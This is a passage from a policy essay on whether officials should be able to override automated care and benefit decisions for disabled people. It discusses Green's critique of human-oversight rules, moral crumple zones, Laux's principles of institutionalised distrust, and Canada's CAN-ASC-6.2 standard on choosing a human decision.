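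The argument about closed lists also assumes that benefit law is the only relevant law. Where a duty to accommodate applies, a fact can matter even if the benefit rules do not mention it. Someone must then decide whether an adjustment is reasonable or would impose a disproportionate burden. Huq says machines are not suitable for decisions with an ethical component, and this seems to be one. His position therefore allows a human to decide on accommodations, even if a machine makes the first calculation.

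### Fair shares

When the budget is fixed, an override that gives one person more care leaves less for others. Suppose a programme divides 14,000 hours of care a week equally among 1,000 people, so that each gets 14 hours. Raising 50 of them to 25 hours would take about 35 minutes a week from each of the other 950, and raising 300 would take nearly five hours from each of the other 700. In practice, the waiting list may grow instead, which is harder to see.

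The extra hours may also go to the people who are best at asking. GAO found that judges allowed benefits nearly three times as often when claimants had a representative, such as a lawyer or a relative. Representatives may choose stronger cases, so the difference does not measure how much they help. But many people have nobody to ask on their behalf, as the Idaho case showed.

An official with a limited number of overrides must also decide when to use them. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from the standard rule only a fixed number of times. The best strategy is to use an override only if the gain is larger than the expected value of saving it for a later case. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, the caseworker should wait for the enormous ones.

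Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers could give a household scarce transitional housing instead of emergency shelter. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, and their overrides shifted towards whichever service had places open. The researchers had to infer the standard rule from past assignments, and staffing or intake schedules could explain the timing.

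If disability services worked the same way, someone who applied near the end of the budget year might get less than someone with identical needs who applied earlier. Under a duty to accommodate, an official could not refuse the woman with multiple sclerosis merely to save an override for a later applicant.

Australian ministers and officials have relied on versions of the fair-shares argument. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, opposed the override bill partly because, he said, it would cost billions and make others wait longer. For the NDIS, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) to a bill on the scheme's future argues for both consistency and affordability. The bill would make eligibility assessments "more consistent" and allow unscheduled plan reassessments only for a "genuine and ongoing change" in support needs. People whose needs rise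 and fall may find that condition hard to meet. The memorandum also describes a power to reduce funding for whole groups of supports to keep the scheme affordable.

Some disability organisations share the concern about consistency. Amaze (2026), an Australian autism organisation, welcomed the new NDIS planning method as a chance to promote "greater equity and consistency", while asking for practices that strengthen people's choice and control. According to People with Disability Australia, other organisations objected that the changes also seem to narrow the grounds for challenging a decision.

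The fair-shares argument assumes that the shares were fair before anyone overrode them. If the woman needs 25 hours and the formula gives her 14, other people already have some of the hours that a fair division would have given her, so an override corrects the division. The argument is much stronger against mistaken overrides, and against a system that reviews only the cases of people who know how to complain. An agency can reduce that second problem by looking for cases itself instead of waiting for requests.

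### A second automated review

Software might be able to look for those cases. Most of the tools discussed so far work with fixed fields, but current language models can also read free text. The woman with multiple sclerosis could describe a bad day or attach a letter from her neurologist. A model could detect that the form captured none of this and recommend a second visit or more hours.

This seriously challenges the case for a human override, which assumes that a person is needed to take in the facts the form omits. A model with plenty of time may do this better than an official with ten minutes. An agency could also run the model on every file, so people would get a review without having to know it was possible or find someone to request it.

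However, language models also produce some noise. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. When she ran the same set-up repeatedly, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78 per cent of the labels. She also compared eight set-ups that an organisation might reasonably choose, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 68 to 70 per cent, but for 24.3 per cent of the questions the label depended on the set-up.

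For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label but human coders had given a different one, so agreement between the set-ups did not show that they were right. A model that checks its own earlier decision, or that of a similar model, may therefore repeat a mistake and make the result look more reliable than it is.

Yorke's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a new model would handle a disability file, because sorting parliamentary questions is much simpler than assessing someone's care needs and GPT-4o is well behind current models. A direct test would give officials and models the same past files, with all the free text, and compare their decisions with those of specialists who had met the applicants and had plenty of time. It would need separate results for people with rare or fluctuating conditions.

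If the law obliges an agency to apply a formula, even a model that interpreted the woman's letter perfectly could not depart from the formula, just as an Australian aged care delegate cannot. Parliament would have to authorise the software to do so, or authorise an official to act on its advice. Under the UK's data protection rules, a second automated review would not count as human intervention, so she could still ask for a person to intervene.

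Some applicants would also struggle to give the model useful information. The Human Technology Institute's *NDIS Bill submission* warns of catastrophic harm if automation does not account for the human support disabled people require to get their needs understood. A person with an intellectual disability may need someone to ask follow-up questions, wait for answers and notice what is missing.

An agency could let a model search every file for unmet needs and refer likely cases to an official with power to act. The agency's choice of settings would then partly determine whose cases reached the official. In Yorke's experiment, the same confidence threshold flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of outputs for human review, depending on the set-up. For 100,000 files, that range would mean between 900 and 41,000 referrals.

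### Average accuracy and errors at the edges

Consistency has no merit when the rule is wrong for a whole group. If a formula gives everyone with a fluctuating condition too few hours, applying it without exceptions treats them all unfairly. Barrett argues that consistency can even make unfairness "invisible, defensible and enormous". Solove and Matsumi object that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be measured, which changes the nature of the decision. The woman's case is then decided by her score rather than by what she needs to live decently.

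Replies to Sunstein tend to dispute how far his argument extends. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of the theory but argues that public bodies will misuse algorithms if they neglect empirical and technical problems. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* criticizes *Noise*, the book Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, for glossing over how AI works.

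Low noise and high average accuracy may not settle whether overrides should be limited. Suppose officials misjudge everyone's true need by four hours, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A formula is exactly right for 95 per cent of people but 11 hours short for the 5 per cent with fluctuating conditions. Statisticians often square errors before averaging them, so that large mistakes count for more. On this measure, the officials' average error is 16 and the formula's is about 6. The formula is better overall, but everyone in the 5 per cent would do better with an official.

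If officials override the formula for all of the 5 per cent and nobody else, the average falls to 0.8. Needless overrides for other applicants raise it, but it stays below the formula's 6 unless officials make them for more than about a third of those applicants. If officials find only half of the people with fluctuating conditions, the average reaches 6 once about 17 per cent of the other applicants receive needless overrides.

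These figures are invented, and real officials might make larger mistakes. But the evidence on noise mostly concerns people who decide every case, so it is a weaker argument against letting officials occasionally depart from a formula. Whether they choose the right cases matters more.

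## The case that override rules give false assurance

Ben Green, who also distrusts government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that officials usually choose the wrong decisions to override, so a rule that relies on them protects few people. He thinks such a rule can also do harm by reassuring the public about systems that agencies should repair or abandon.

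### What governments ask officials to do

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their main demand:

| Main demand | Documents | What the official must do | Green's objection |
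|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions, or safeguards for them | 20 | Take some part in the decision, or review it on request | Officials already take part in most important decisions, and a token signature can be enough |
| Human discretion | 14 | Decide whether to follow the system | Officials tend to follow wrong outputs and depart from right ones |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

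The GDPR is among the 20, Canada's directive among the 14, and earlier ICO guidance among the seven. The Australian Ombudsman's proposal to let aged care delegates substitute their own decision would belong with the documents on discretion.

The survey shows what governments ask officials to do. Green's evidence on whether they can do it comes from experiments and field studies by many researchers. The public officials in his examples are mostly judges and police officers, whose work differs a good deal from assessing someone's care needs.

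### Why Green thinks the rules backfire

The first flaw, in Green's view, is that the task is close to impossible. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then expects the same staff to notice its mistakes. He considers this harder than making the prediction oneself. Better methods, such as having officials record their own prediction before they see the algorithm's, might help, but he doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem.

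This reasoning applies less well to disability services. Nobody has shown that the Australian aged care tool measures people's needs better than assessors do, and an assessor may have seen things that the tool has no field for.

Green also sees a contradiction in wanting both an algorithm's consistency and an official's flexibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, it has to be good enough for that purpose.

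The second flaw is that oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. If an agency wants overrides because it doubts the system's accuracy, Green says, it should improve the system or stop using it. If the system ignores something that matters, the agency should add it, or stop using the system if that isn't feasible. An agency that knew about the woman's bad days would therefore have to change the form rather than trust assessors to make up for it.

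Agencies sometimes promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its role when criticised. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. The psychology magazine In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and warns that this can happen even if the human improves nothing. That evidence supports Green's account of public opinion, but it does not show that an agency adopted a bad system because it could promise human oversight.

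*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that sorted job seekers in Poland into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override it, but this gave job seekers little protection in practice. The advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These failures came largely from management, so they are weak evidence that people cannot oversee automated decisions well under better conditions.

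### Who takes the blame

A power to override also gives the agency someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

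Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had made serious mistakes. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage to avoid shutting down the reactor. An official who approves 14 hours of care from a form that omits bad days is in a similar position to those operators.

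Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green thinks operators should still bear some responsibility, but he would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking the agency expected.

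Elish studied how the public assigns blame, which can differ from legal liability. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the cases took nearly two years to become public, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Inadequate care usually harms people slowly and without publicity, so the comparison with accidents is imperfect.

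The Australian dispute fits her theory in another way. Assessors could not change the aged care tool's results, so critics blamed the minister and his department. If the override had stayed, the department could have answered each complaint by saying the assessor had been free to correct the result. Removing it made responsibility clearer, but older people lost a quick way to correct their funding.

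### "A human in the loop"

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop", which agencies and suppliers often use for such arrangements. They compare it with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The phrase makes sense for a remote-controlled machine, they argue, because the machine's sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no such return path. The phrase also leaves out what the person sees, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

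Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human is helping to train the system or deciding real cases and, if the cases are real, what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. The NDIS promise that trained staff will always approve plans does badly on these questions if, as Guardian Australia reported, the staff cannot amend the plans. They might still catch errors such as a missing page or a wrong name.

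*Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper that builds on Green's work, so it adds little independent evidence for his conclusions. It does not estimate how often agencies make empty claims about human involvement. Its questions are still useful because anyone can put them to an agency without understanding the software.

### Evidence and approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm for important decisions. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair for the task and outsiders can examine its code and data.

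If a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only humans should decide. If it requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. In mixed cases, humans decide by default, and the agency may involve the algorithm only as far as careful research shows a benefit.

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then tests with the officials who would use the system, and continued monitoring after launch. Taylor Fry recommended a limited version of this for the Australian tool, advising that it run for a while without affecting anyone's funding.

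In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. For local government, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them.

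Under Green's scheme, a human should decide how much care someone with fluctuating symptoms needs, even if the algorithm is good, because the decision requires a lot of discretion. There would then be no automated decision to override. But leaving the decision to humans would also bring back the differences between officials that GAO found among disability judges, which the scheme does not remove.

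Public approval is also a weak protection for small groups. A council might approve a tool that works for 99.8 per cent of residents and fails the rest. Arkansas could have brought back its care algorithm just by giving the public proper notice. Green's demand for evidence would have made this harder, but only if the tests had reported results separately for people with different disabilities.

### Designing for distrust

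Johann Laux, who co-wrote the paper that distinguishes gates from switches, takes Green's criticisms as a reason to design oversight better. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that overseers fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that people in power may fail, which is why they have elections and independent courts. He applies the same attitude to people who oversee AI, through six principles:

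- *Justification:* institutions test whether overseers can do their job.
- *Periodical mandates:* auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on the companies they audit.
- *Collective decisions:* several people decide together.
- *Limited competence:* oversight bodies check one another, and none can take over all the decisions.
- *Justiciability and accountability:* people can appeal or go to court.
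- *Transparency:* institutions publish how their oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to build expertise. He also thinks two overseers are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and recommends at least three for that purpose. Even three would not help the woman with multiple sclerosis if they all worked from the same form, because none would know about her bad days.

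Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but warns that some goals are hard to test. People agree that deaths and injuries are bad, but they disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a written justification can create "illusions of normative certainty". Testing whether 25 hours of care is the right number is just as hard, so an approval certificate could also give false assurance.

He also raises the possibility of making overseers liable when they fail deliberately or through negligence. This might make officials more careful, but it could turn them into the crumple zone Elish describes. According to the EDPS, officials already hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

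### Whether to remove the override

Overrides can fail often and still leave people better off than they would be without them. Suppose 100 people receive too little care and all ask for a review. If the reviewers help only 30, they fail in 70 per cent of cases, but abolishing overrides would leave 100 people short of care instead of 70. The harm from mistaken overrides could outweigh that benefit, so the comparison has to include it.

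The second flaw Green identifies could change the result, because the override would do more harm than good if it persuaded the agency to put off a repair that would have helped 90 of the 100. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human discretion when they defend their tools, but he does not compare agencies that allow overrides with agencies that don't. In Arkansas, Idaho and Australia, governments took discretion away from officials and kept using their tools, so having no override to cite did not make them cautious. In Australia, the lack of an override did help draw attention to the algorithm, which might otherwise have escaped an Ombudsman's inquiry.

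In *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Himmelreich, a scholar at Syracuse University, goes further than Green, arguing that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore an AI system's advice when they need it most. On this view, decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the advice. This is sensible only if the advice is good in difficult cases. The woman's case is difficult because the form leaves out the relevant facts, and a commitment to follow the system would make the mistake permanent.

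Green writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight" and let algorithms operate by themselves. A government that cited his evidence to abolish an override but kept an untested algorithm would be leaving out part of his argument.

His own proposal, approval before use, does not help someone who has already received a wrong decision, and even a well-tested system will get some cases wrong. If a legislature adopted the proposal tomorrow, the woman who was granted 14 hours last week would still need someone with the power to change the figure.

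Green would probably reply that far fewer people would be in her position if agencies had to prove that their systems worked. He points out that people have to ask for a review after the harm has begun, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Some participants in Idaho, for example, had nobody to file an appeal for them. He would also expect many reviewers to get her case wrong. These are good reasons not to rely on overrides alone, but they don't give her another remedy.

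His evidence may also understate how well reviews work when people ask for them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually centres on the person who operates the system. An official who checks a prediction against an unchanged file has a different task from one who hears the woman describe a bad morning, because she supplies a fact the system lacked.

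An agency can test a system before use and still let people override its decisions afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approving each decision, intervening in exceptions and reviewing overall performance, and notes that each has benefits and drawbacks. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises common assumptions about oversight but still calls it "a necessary safeguard". The EDPS says oversight should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses. A law could require both safeguards and forbid an agency to cite the override as proof that its system is safe.

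### People whom a system cannot serve

If a system cannot assess some group of disabled people, the agency should not use it on them, no matter who signs the result, because a signature adds no information about the woman's bad days. This part of Green's argument holds even if officials are better reviewers than he thinks.

Green rates algorithms by the type of decision, but the same algorithm may be trustworthy for people with stable conditions and not for people whose needs fluctuate. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,200 people who gave identical answers had fluctuating conditions. If human assessors saw those 100 people on several different days, the agency could recalculate the formula for the rest, who would then get the 13 hours they needed. This is narrower than halting the system for everyone, which the Canadian guide treats as a separate duty.

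The agency would have to identify the 100 before the system decided. It would find some of them through a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, and more by asking everyone at first contact whether their needs change from day to day. The EDPS wants welfare systems to hand unusual cases to a person, but warns against assuming that the systems will recognise them. The woman's answers looked ordinary. Anyone the agency missed would still depend on an override.

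Taking people out of an automated system can also leave them waiting, as applicants in Arkansas found when a court stopped the state from using its algorithm. An agency that sends people with fluctuating conditions to human assessors has to employ enough assessors and let them ask about more than one day.

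## The case for letting disabled people choose a human decision

Applicants usually know whether they have a fluctuating condition, but the agency may not. If they could choose a human decision at the start, the agency would not have to identify them, and they would not have to wait for a wrong result before anyone listened. Canada's national standard on AI and disability, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, relies largely on this idea. Accessibility Standards Canada published it in December 2025 as a voluntary standard, so its "shall" clauses bind only organisations that choose to comply.

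### What the standard requires

Clause 11.2.6 goes furthest, barring organisations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions "without their informed consent, understanding and access to equivalent alternatives". An alternative is equivalent if it is as available, timely, cheap and convenient for the disabled person as the AI-assisted decision. "AI-assisted" also covers a decision that an official makes with a system's help, so the woman with multiple sclerosis would have a choice even if an official with full authority would check the system's figure. The standard's definition of an AI system probably includes a calculator that follows fixed rules.

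Under Clause 11.4.3, any client, employee or other person affected, disabled or not, can request another process that is equally full-featured and timely. They choose whether a human handles the case without AI or directly oversees and verifies a decision made with it. The organisation must tell people how to correct, contest, change or reverse a decision that a system made or helped to make.

The standard never uses the word "override", and "reverse" is one of the two nearest terms. Clause 12.12 requires a procedure for challenges and a chance to appeal against the proposed remedy. But no clause specifies who may replace a system's result or when they should.

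Clause 12.11, which covers who the human should be, contains the other near-equivalent, "final determination". It says disabled people must be able to request either a decision by someone who knows disabled people's needs in the field concerned, or supervision or a final determination by such a person, guided by the AI. This clause is the most useful one for the woman with multiple sclerosis, because an assessor who knew the disease would ask about her bad days.

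An organisation might read the "or" as permission to offer only a person guided by the AI, who could simply confirm the system's output. Clause 11.4.3 supports a more generous reading, because it leaves the choice to the individual. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Overview of Draft Standard ASC-6.2 Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) also supports that reading, because it promised a human decision-maker to anyone who did not want AI to decide about them.

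Clause 12.11 calls for expertise but does not mention legal discretion. A human alternative helps little if the law binds the human to the same formula. For example, an Australian aged care delegate who had worked with motor neurone disease for 20 years would still have to issue the tool's result.

Clause 11.4.5 requires a traceable chain of human responsibility, to make clear who is accountable for the accessibility and equity of a system's decisions. Under clause 12.10, the organisation must also give people the names and contact details of those who are accountable. A chain of responsibility is fairer than holding only the person who signs responsible, because that person may not be at fault. In Accessibility Standards Canada's technical guide of August 2024, which preceded the standard, responsibility depends on the stage at which the harm entered the system. If the form has no field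 for bad days, the people who approved it should answer for that, rather than the official whom Elish would expect to take the blame.

Clause 12.8.2 requires a public registry of harms, contested decisions, reported barriers and inequitable treatment. It has to cover low-, medium- and high-impact decisions, since many small harms can add up for one person. A registry could expose patterns that a single file would not show, and applicants could consult it before deciding whether to let the system assess them. But an organisation may add someone's feedback only with their consent and only if it can anonymise the entry. Anonymising is difficult when the person's condition identifies them, so the registry may have the fewest entries about the people furthest from the average.

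Finally, clause 12.13.3 requires an organisation to halt a system that has degraded until it no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria. The halt lasts until the organisation fixes the problem or ends the system permanently. An agency that had kept human assessors could send them some of the waiting cases, which Arkansas could not do when a court stopped its algorithm. But assessors hired for a tenth of the cases could not take on all of them.

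### Choosing beforehand and correcting afterwards

Someone who chooses in advance to have a human decide does not have to show that the system is wrong. The woman with multiple sclerosis would not need to find the flaw in the form, meet a deadline or live on 14 hours of care while a reviewer considered her case. If she chose a decision made without AI, the assessor would never see the figure of 14 and so could not defer to it.

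The disadvantage of opting out in advance is that a disabled person has to choose without knowing what the system would have given her, which might have been more than a cautious assessor would give. People who have no reason to distrust the form will probably not opt out, and many of them will learn that it left something out only when the result arrives and they need it corrected.

A human decision can also be wrong, so a disabled person who chooses one still needs access to a review or an appeal, like anyone else. Guidance on AI systems from the Inclusive Design Research Centre, which Treviranus directs, calls for mandatory human review of negative decisions and a clear route of appeal, as well as the choice of a human decision.

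### Why people should not have to be harmed first

The reasoning behind the standard is largely Treviranus's. Her centre prepared the draft and she chaired the committee that finished it, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. The other 16 members included people from Statistics Canada, Adobe and the European Disability Forum, and the draft went through public review from March to May 2025. A varied group therefore accepted her argument, but the standard is not independent evidence for it.

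In an earlier presentation to W3C, the organisation that develops web standards, Treviranus distinguished three sources of discrimination by AI. Disabled people may be missing from the data, and human prejudice may affect how developers label or interpret it. The third source, which she considers more fundamental, is statistical reasoning itself. Developers can work on the first two by collecting better data and labelling it more carefully. But *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (Treviranus, 2024) argues that even if disabled people appear in the data in fair proportion, "the machine will still side with the statistically average". An interview with her on the design podcast This is HCD describes how adding data about disabled people can even make a system more confident and more wrong.

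She thinks the usual safeguards have the same weakness. According to the 2024 guide, risk-based rules weigh harm to a few people against benefits to many, and the few tend to lose. Impact assessments leave out statistical discrimination, the harm that decisions based on averages do to people far from the average. Harm-based rules depend on reports made after the damage is done. The woman with multiple sclerosis would have to go without enough care, then report it and persuade someone that one case mattered.

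Clause 11.2.2 of the standard is meant to break this sequence. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, an organisation may not delay protecting disabled people on the grounds that nobody can quantify the risk. A right to choose a human decision fits this approach, since people can use it without proving that the system fails them. Charlotte-Anne Malischewski, who heads the Canadian Human Rights Commission, made a similar point in June 2026: "We cannot wait to discover harms after the fact". *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities* (So, 2026) reports that she was calling for oversight and safeguards in general, not for a right to choose a human decision.

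Treviranus overstates the problem with averages when she writes that statistical conclusions hold only for the average. A formula that sets a bed's length at 20 centimetres more than its user's height works for someone who is 2.1 metres tall. A model can be right about unusual people if it has the facts that make them unusual and the same relationship holds for them as for others. Current language models can also work from a description of one person's circumstances, without being given many similar cases.

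Models fail when the crucial fact is missing, or when a relationship is different for a small group and there are few cases to learn it from. Both problems are likely in disability services. This is enough to justify letting disabled people choose a human decision, though it doesn't show that AI is always wrong about people with unusual circumstances.

Treviranus calls AI life-changing when it turns speech, images or sound into a form that a disabled person can use. Letting people choose a human decision fits this view better than banning automated decisions would, because anyone who prefers the automated system can stay with it.

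### The 50 and 20 per cent thresholds

The 2024 guide did not leave everything to individual choice. It included a flow chart for deciding whether an organisation should use AI on someone at all, according to how much of the training data represents that person, group or community:

- If the share is above 50 per cent, the organisation can use the tool with standard precautions and monitoring.
- If it is between 20 and 50 per cent, a human must monitor the tool and deal with inaccurate results.
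- If it is below 20 per cent, the organisation should not use the tool to make or guide the decision, and should provide an equivalent service through human judgement.

About 27 per cent of Canadians aged 15 and over have a disability, according to *From AI for Some to AI for All* (Jaeger, Lai and Singal, 2026). If the training data mirrored the population, disabled people as a single group would fall in the middle category, but they have too little in common for the combined figure to mean much.

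Almost any single disability group falls in the lowest class. Jaeger and colleagues report that at least 3 per cent of Canadian children and young people are autistic, which is far below the 20 per cent threshold. Nearly three-quarters of all disabled people would have to have the same type of disability for it to reach 20 per cent of the population. The subgroups are small even in a care agency's own records, where everybody is disabled. In the earlier example, about 8 per cent of the people who gave identical answers (100 of 1,200) had fluctuating conditions, so under the flow chart the agency should not have used the tool on them.

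Taken literally, the chart would exclude far too many people. If men made up 49 per cent of the data, they would need human oversight and women would not. AI could not be used at all for people over 75 or for residents of most provinces. Collecting more data would not solve this, because adding records for one group reduces the share of the others. Only one of several separate groups can exceed half of a data set, and at most four can each exceed a fifth.

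A group's share of the training data is also a poor guide to how well a model works for that group. The chart rules out the tool for a group that makes up half a per cent of a million records, although that is 5,000 people, which may be plenty. It allows the tool, with oversight, for a group that makes up 30 per cent of 100 records, which is only 30 people. The chart also can't be applied to a formula that officials wrote themselves, because such a formula has no training data.

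### What replaced the thresholds

The thresholds do not survive in the standard. Its introduction explains that technical precision would not suit the diversity of disabled people or keep pace with changes in AI. Several other provisions changed as well:

| | Technical guide, 2024 | Standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that come with a choice | Those a system would make unsupervised by default | Any that a system makes or assists |
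| People who should not face AI decisions | Those in groups below 20 per cent of the training data | Outliers, where non-discrimination requires it |
| Speed of the human alternative | Same service standards as the automated route | "Equivalently" timely in one clause, "reasonable" in another |
| Disincentives to choosing a human | Organisations should not use them | No general ban; notes to clause 12.11 give examples "without any penalty" |
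| First reply to a complaint | Within 24 hours | "In a timely manner" |

Under clause 12.4.2, the people who plan, develop, run and govern a system must have the expertise to recognise when someone is too much of an outlier for it. An annex gives the example of face images from 100,000 people, more than 90 per cent of whom are not disabled. Flight attendants may use a tool based on these images to check passports, provided that a person can identify travellers immediately and disabled travellers face no delay. An organisation should not use the same images to control a door if there is no other way to open it.

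The flow chart would have ruled out using either tool on disabled people, because they appeared in less than 10 per cent of the images. The annex instead uses two questions: what happens when the tool fails, and whether a person differs so much from the people in the data that the result would be meaningless. These are better questions, but the answers are harder for outsiders to check. An agency could simply assert that the woman with multiple sclerosis was similar enough to its other applicants. Clause 12.8.3 may restore some numerical limits, since it requires organisations to work with national disability organisations to set thresholds for unacceptable risk.

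### Consent to a service that people need

Someone who cannot get out of bed without help is hardly free to refuse a care assessment. If the only alternative to the automated system is no care, their consent to it means nothing. The GDPR's preamble treats consent given to a public authority as doubtful for much the same reason.

The committee's answer, in a note to the definition of informed consent, is that people need a genuine option to say no, with access to an equally effective and timely process in which a human directly oversees and confirms the decision. The woman could then reasonably choose between two ways of getting care. Because the consent depends on the quality of the human alternative, an agency that runs a poor one cannot rely on the signatures it collects.

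Clauses 11.2.6 and 11.4.3 imply different defaults. Under 11.4.3, people have to ask for a human, so the system decides about anyone who doesn't ask. Under 11.2.6, a disabled person should not face an AI-assisted decision without having given informed consent, so a human decides by default. The default in 11.2.6 is much better for people who have nobody to help them ask, like some of the participants in Idaho.

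But an agency can apply that default only if it knows who is disabled. The standard uses the Accessible Canada Act's definition of disability, which includes impairments that are temporary, episodic or not evident. A care service can assume that all its applicants are covered, but a tax office or unemployment service would have to ask everyone for consent or miss many of the people the clause is meant to protect.

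It could also reduce consent to ticking a box. Clause 12.10 requires plain-language information about the data, the factors that determine a decision and the alternatives. This would help, but the woman would have to infer from a list of factors that the form did not cover bad days. A more useful notice would mention that the system does not account for symptoms that change from day to day.

Refusing an automated decision does not keep a person's records out of the system. People can withdraw consent to the use of data that an organisation collected with their consent. If the organisation uses de-identified public service records without consent, clause 12.10.2 requires only that it involve disabled people in deciding how to use them.

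### Delay, disclosure and cost

The human alternative may be slower, and people who need care urgently may accept the automated system for that reason alone. The standard's definition of an equivalent alternative rules out a slower one, but clause 12.11 refers to "reasonable timeliness". If the system took a day and a human took five weeks, an agency might call five weeks reasonable even though it would not be equivalent. An agency could also make the two routes equal by slowing down the automated one.

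In many disability services, the calculation accounts for little of the wait. In Australian aged care, for example, people wait weeks for an assessment before the algorithm produces a result. Having a person make the decision then need not add much delay, unless everyone who chose a human decision had to join a separate queue.

Choosing a human may also reveal a disability. This hardly matters in a care assessment, but it could in a job application or a claim for unemployment benefit. Clause 11.4.3 reduces the problem by offering the choice to everyone, but does not remove it, because disabled people have more reason to choose a human. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a general benefit and 540 of them are disabled, the same proportion as in Canada. If half of the disabled applicants and 5 per cent of the others choose a human, 343 people do so, and 79 per cent of them are disabled. Anyone who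 can see that an applicant chose a human can then guess that the applicant is disabled, and will usually be right. The standard requires organisations to protect personal and health information, but has no specific rule about who may see that choice.

Clause 12.11 creates a further difficulty, because an applicant who wants an assessor with expertise in psychosis has to mention psychosis. The agency could limit the disclosure by sharing it only with the person who assigns cases.

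The route to a human decision must itself be accessible. MacDonald (2026), a lawyer with profound hearing loss, writes in *The accessibility question missing from law firms’ AI rush* that a telephone number does little to help someone who cannot use the phone.

Letting people choose a human decision costs more than automating every case. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 cases a year, at $200 for a human decision and $10 for an automated one. Full automation would cut the cost from $20 million to $1 million. If 10 per cent of people chose a human, the total would be $2.9 million, and the agency would still keep 90 per cent of the saving. If 60 per cent did, the total would rise to $12.4 million, but that would also suggest that most people did not trust the system.

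These invented figures leave out the cost of keeping specialists available when few people ask for them. The standard requires organisations that replace human decision-makers with AI to retain people with the necessary expertise, partly because, according to the 2024 guide, human skills deteriorate without use. The Inclusive Design Research Centre gives the example of a government that introduces a chatbot for benefit applicants, assumes that access has improved and cuts back its human support. People with unusual needs then get incomplete answers and have nobody else to ask. The standard sets no limit on what an organisation must spend, whereas the duty to accommodate in Canadian human rights law applies only up to the point of undue hardship. A legislature that copied the standard's clauses would probably have to add a similar limit.

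Letting people choose a human decision could also make the automated system worse for those who still use it. If people with fluctuating conditions mostly choose a human, the system will collect fewer records about them, and a later version may serve them even worse. Others may never learn that they can opt out. The agency can reduce both effects by using what it learns from human decisions to improve the form, and clause 12.13.4 requires it to update a system when it identifies harm to disabled people.

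### Adoption and criticism since December 2025

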